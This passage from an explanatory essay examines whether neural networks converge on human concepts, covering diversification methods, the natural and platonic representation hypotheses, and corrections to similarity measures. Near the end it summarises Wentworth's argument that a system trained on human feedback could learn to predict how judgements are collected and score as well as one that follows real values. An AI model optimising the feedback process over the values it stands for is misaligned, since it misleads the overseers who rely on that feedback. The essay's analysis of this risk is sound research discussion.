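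The first reader also distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. Under the useful version, which is weaker, there are many good ways to divide up the world, and a learner that tries enough of them will find the human one. Diversification needs only this version, because it can succeed if "bird" is one of the rules found, even if the others have no human name. But the set of rules must then be large enough to include the human concept, and Benoit and colleagues' experiments with more models don't suggest that larger sets help much.

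### Concepts separated by gaps in the data

ACE depends on the related assumption that boundaries between human concepts lie in regions that contain few inputs. Daniels and colleagues justify this by appealing to the natural abstractions hypothesis. ACE's loss treats the heads' most confident disagreements as correct labels, which moves each boundary into such regions. If the assumption holds, the loss should favour "bird" and "background" over a blend of the two.

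The square shows the effect of such gaps. Suppose its coordinates run from −1 to 1 and every point lies within 0.1 of the middle of a quadrant, similar to the tightly clustered version that Daniels and colleagues used. A straight boundary through the centre then cuts through a cluster only if it is within about eight degrees of the diagonal. More than four fifths of the boundaries that fit the source data therefore give one of two labellings, "right of centre" or "below centre". When points fill the square evenly, there are no gaps, so every small turn of the boundary changes some labels and these two rules have no such advantage.

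This gives some substance to the idea that concepts are discrete. If few inputs lie near a boundary, moving it slightly changes almost nothing, so neighbouring boundaries amount to the same concept. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that every human concept has few inputs near its boundary. People age continuously, hair comes in every shade between blond and brown, and a mouth can be open by any amount. CelebA's yes-or-no labels divide these ranges at points where many portraits probably lie.

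A gap can also separate inputs by something unrelated to the intended concept, as differences in staining might separate two hospitals' slides. The network affects which inputs lie close together, because ACE places its boundaries in the network's internal representation. Gaps between concepts may therefore appear only after suitable pretraining.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Daniels and colleagues also cite the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow larger and more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, on this account, images, texts and sounds are partial views of the same reality, so better models of any of them should approach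 the same description of it.

The usual evidence is a similarity score. Researchers give two networks the same inputs, or give one network images and the other their captions, and record the list of numbers each network produces for each input. They then compare how the inputs are arranged in the two sets of lists. Global measures use all the inputs at once, while local measures depend only on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

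Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first is width, the number of values in the list a network produces for each input. Two networks that produce unrelated random numbers should have a similarity of zero, but many global measures give them a higher score as the ratio of width to the number of inputs rises. Linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure, gives them roughly d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.5 for a width of 1,000.

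Local measures have a much lower baseline. For each of n inputs, two unrelated networks share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of the k nearest neighbours, whatever the networks' width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is about 1%.

Network depth is the other problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

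To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's outputs, so that the two networks' outputs were no longer paired by input, and recalculated the similarity each time. A real score counted only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. When the original comparison took the highest score over all layers, they did the same with the shuffled data.

After this correction, the growing similarity on global measures largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, even when one network processed images and the other text, but the distances between those inputs differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

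Other papers from 2026 also treat the local result as more robust but disagree about what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. It adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. An input's nearest neighbours are determined by ranking, while many global measures depend on sizes and distances. Either this difference or the difference in scale could explain the contrasting results.

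A rule that gives neighbouring inputs the same label should be easier to learn than one that separates them at random. Shared neighbourhoods would therefore help explain why some of the same rules are easy for different networks to learn. But many rules can keep the same neighbours together. If a photograph of a duck on a lake has other ducks on lakes as its neighbours, sorting by bird and sorting by background both group it with them. Two networks could therefore have identical neighbourhoods and still learn different rules from the same labels.

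### How far the experiments support convergence

Some results suggest that networks share a modest number of recognisable features. Quite different methods have separated the same features. DivDis and D-BAT use disagreement on target images, while Yunis blocked the strongest directions in a network's weights, and all three got networks to use the photograph as well as the digit in MNIST-CIFAR. A single network can also represent several useful features at once. DivDis's heads share a backbone, and Teney and colleagues found better tumour classifiers using features that ordinary training had already produced.

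But these successes mostly involve features that people had named in advance and built into the benchmarks. The scores couldn't reveal a good rule that nobody had named. Researchers who examined what the models used, without assuming the answer, often found less familiar features, such as isolated pixels or overall colour.

Testing only human concepts can also make networks seem more alike than they are. Atanov and colleagues compared the agreement scores of ResNet-18 and a fully connected network across labellings. On the human groupings alone, the scores correlated at 0.8, which suggests that the same groupings are easy for both networks to learn. When the comparison also included labellings found with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17.

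This is a serious problem for a strong claim of convergence, but it doesn't refute the platonic hypothesis. Atanov and colleagues used fairly small networks and one collection of tiny photographs, whereas the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, pretrained networks were usually better at finding the intended feature than networks trained from scratch, as expected if broad training leads to more human-like features. But the pretrained networks differed greatly from one another, so any such convergence was far from complete in these models.

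A more informative experiment would use natural data with no planted shortcut. Researchers could train a diverse set of models with each of several unrelated architectures, check whether the same rules recur across architectures, and ask people to describe each rule from examples without knowing which network produced it. If the same rules recurred and people could describe them, that would be evidence for natural abstractions. If people couldn't describe them, the result would support the view that networks converge with one another but not on human concepts.

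### Which features exist, and which one a label means

Even a learner that has all the same concepts as humans may not know which one a label refers to. Two people who share the concepts "bird" and "background", for example, can still be unable to tell from Waterbirds-CC which one the labels describe.

"Alignment By Default" makes the same distinction for human values. Wentworth thinks it is harder to get a system to act on the right concept than to get it to learn that concept. He gave about a 70% chance that many systems trained to predict the world would represent human values in some simple way. If a system did, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that training on human feedback would make it act on that representation. Feedback depends on both what people value and how their judgements are collected, so a system that learns to predict the collection process can score as well as one that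 uses the values, or better.

Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs whenever there is a waterbird over water, it could represent the bird, the water, or "either a waterbird or water". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the platonic hypothesis can't resolve this, because they only compare patterns of correlation. It suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task. Target images that separate the bird from the water serve a similar purpose, since they show which one a model's answers depend on.

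The diversification experiments provide evidence about which features a network can represent and use. Information about what the label means had to come from another source, usually labelled target images or the test labels.

The two questions are still connected, because a short list of shared concepts would make it possible to work out what a label means from far fewer examples. If the only candidates are "bird" and "background", one correctly labelled photograph of a waterbird over land is enough to decide between them. That same example would give no information about other photographs if every possible labelling were a candidate.
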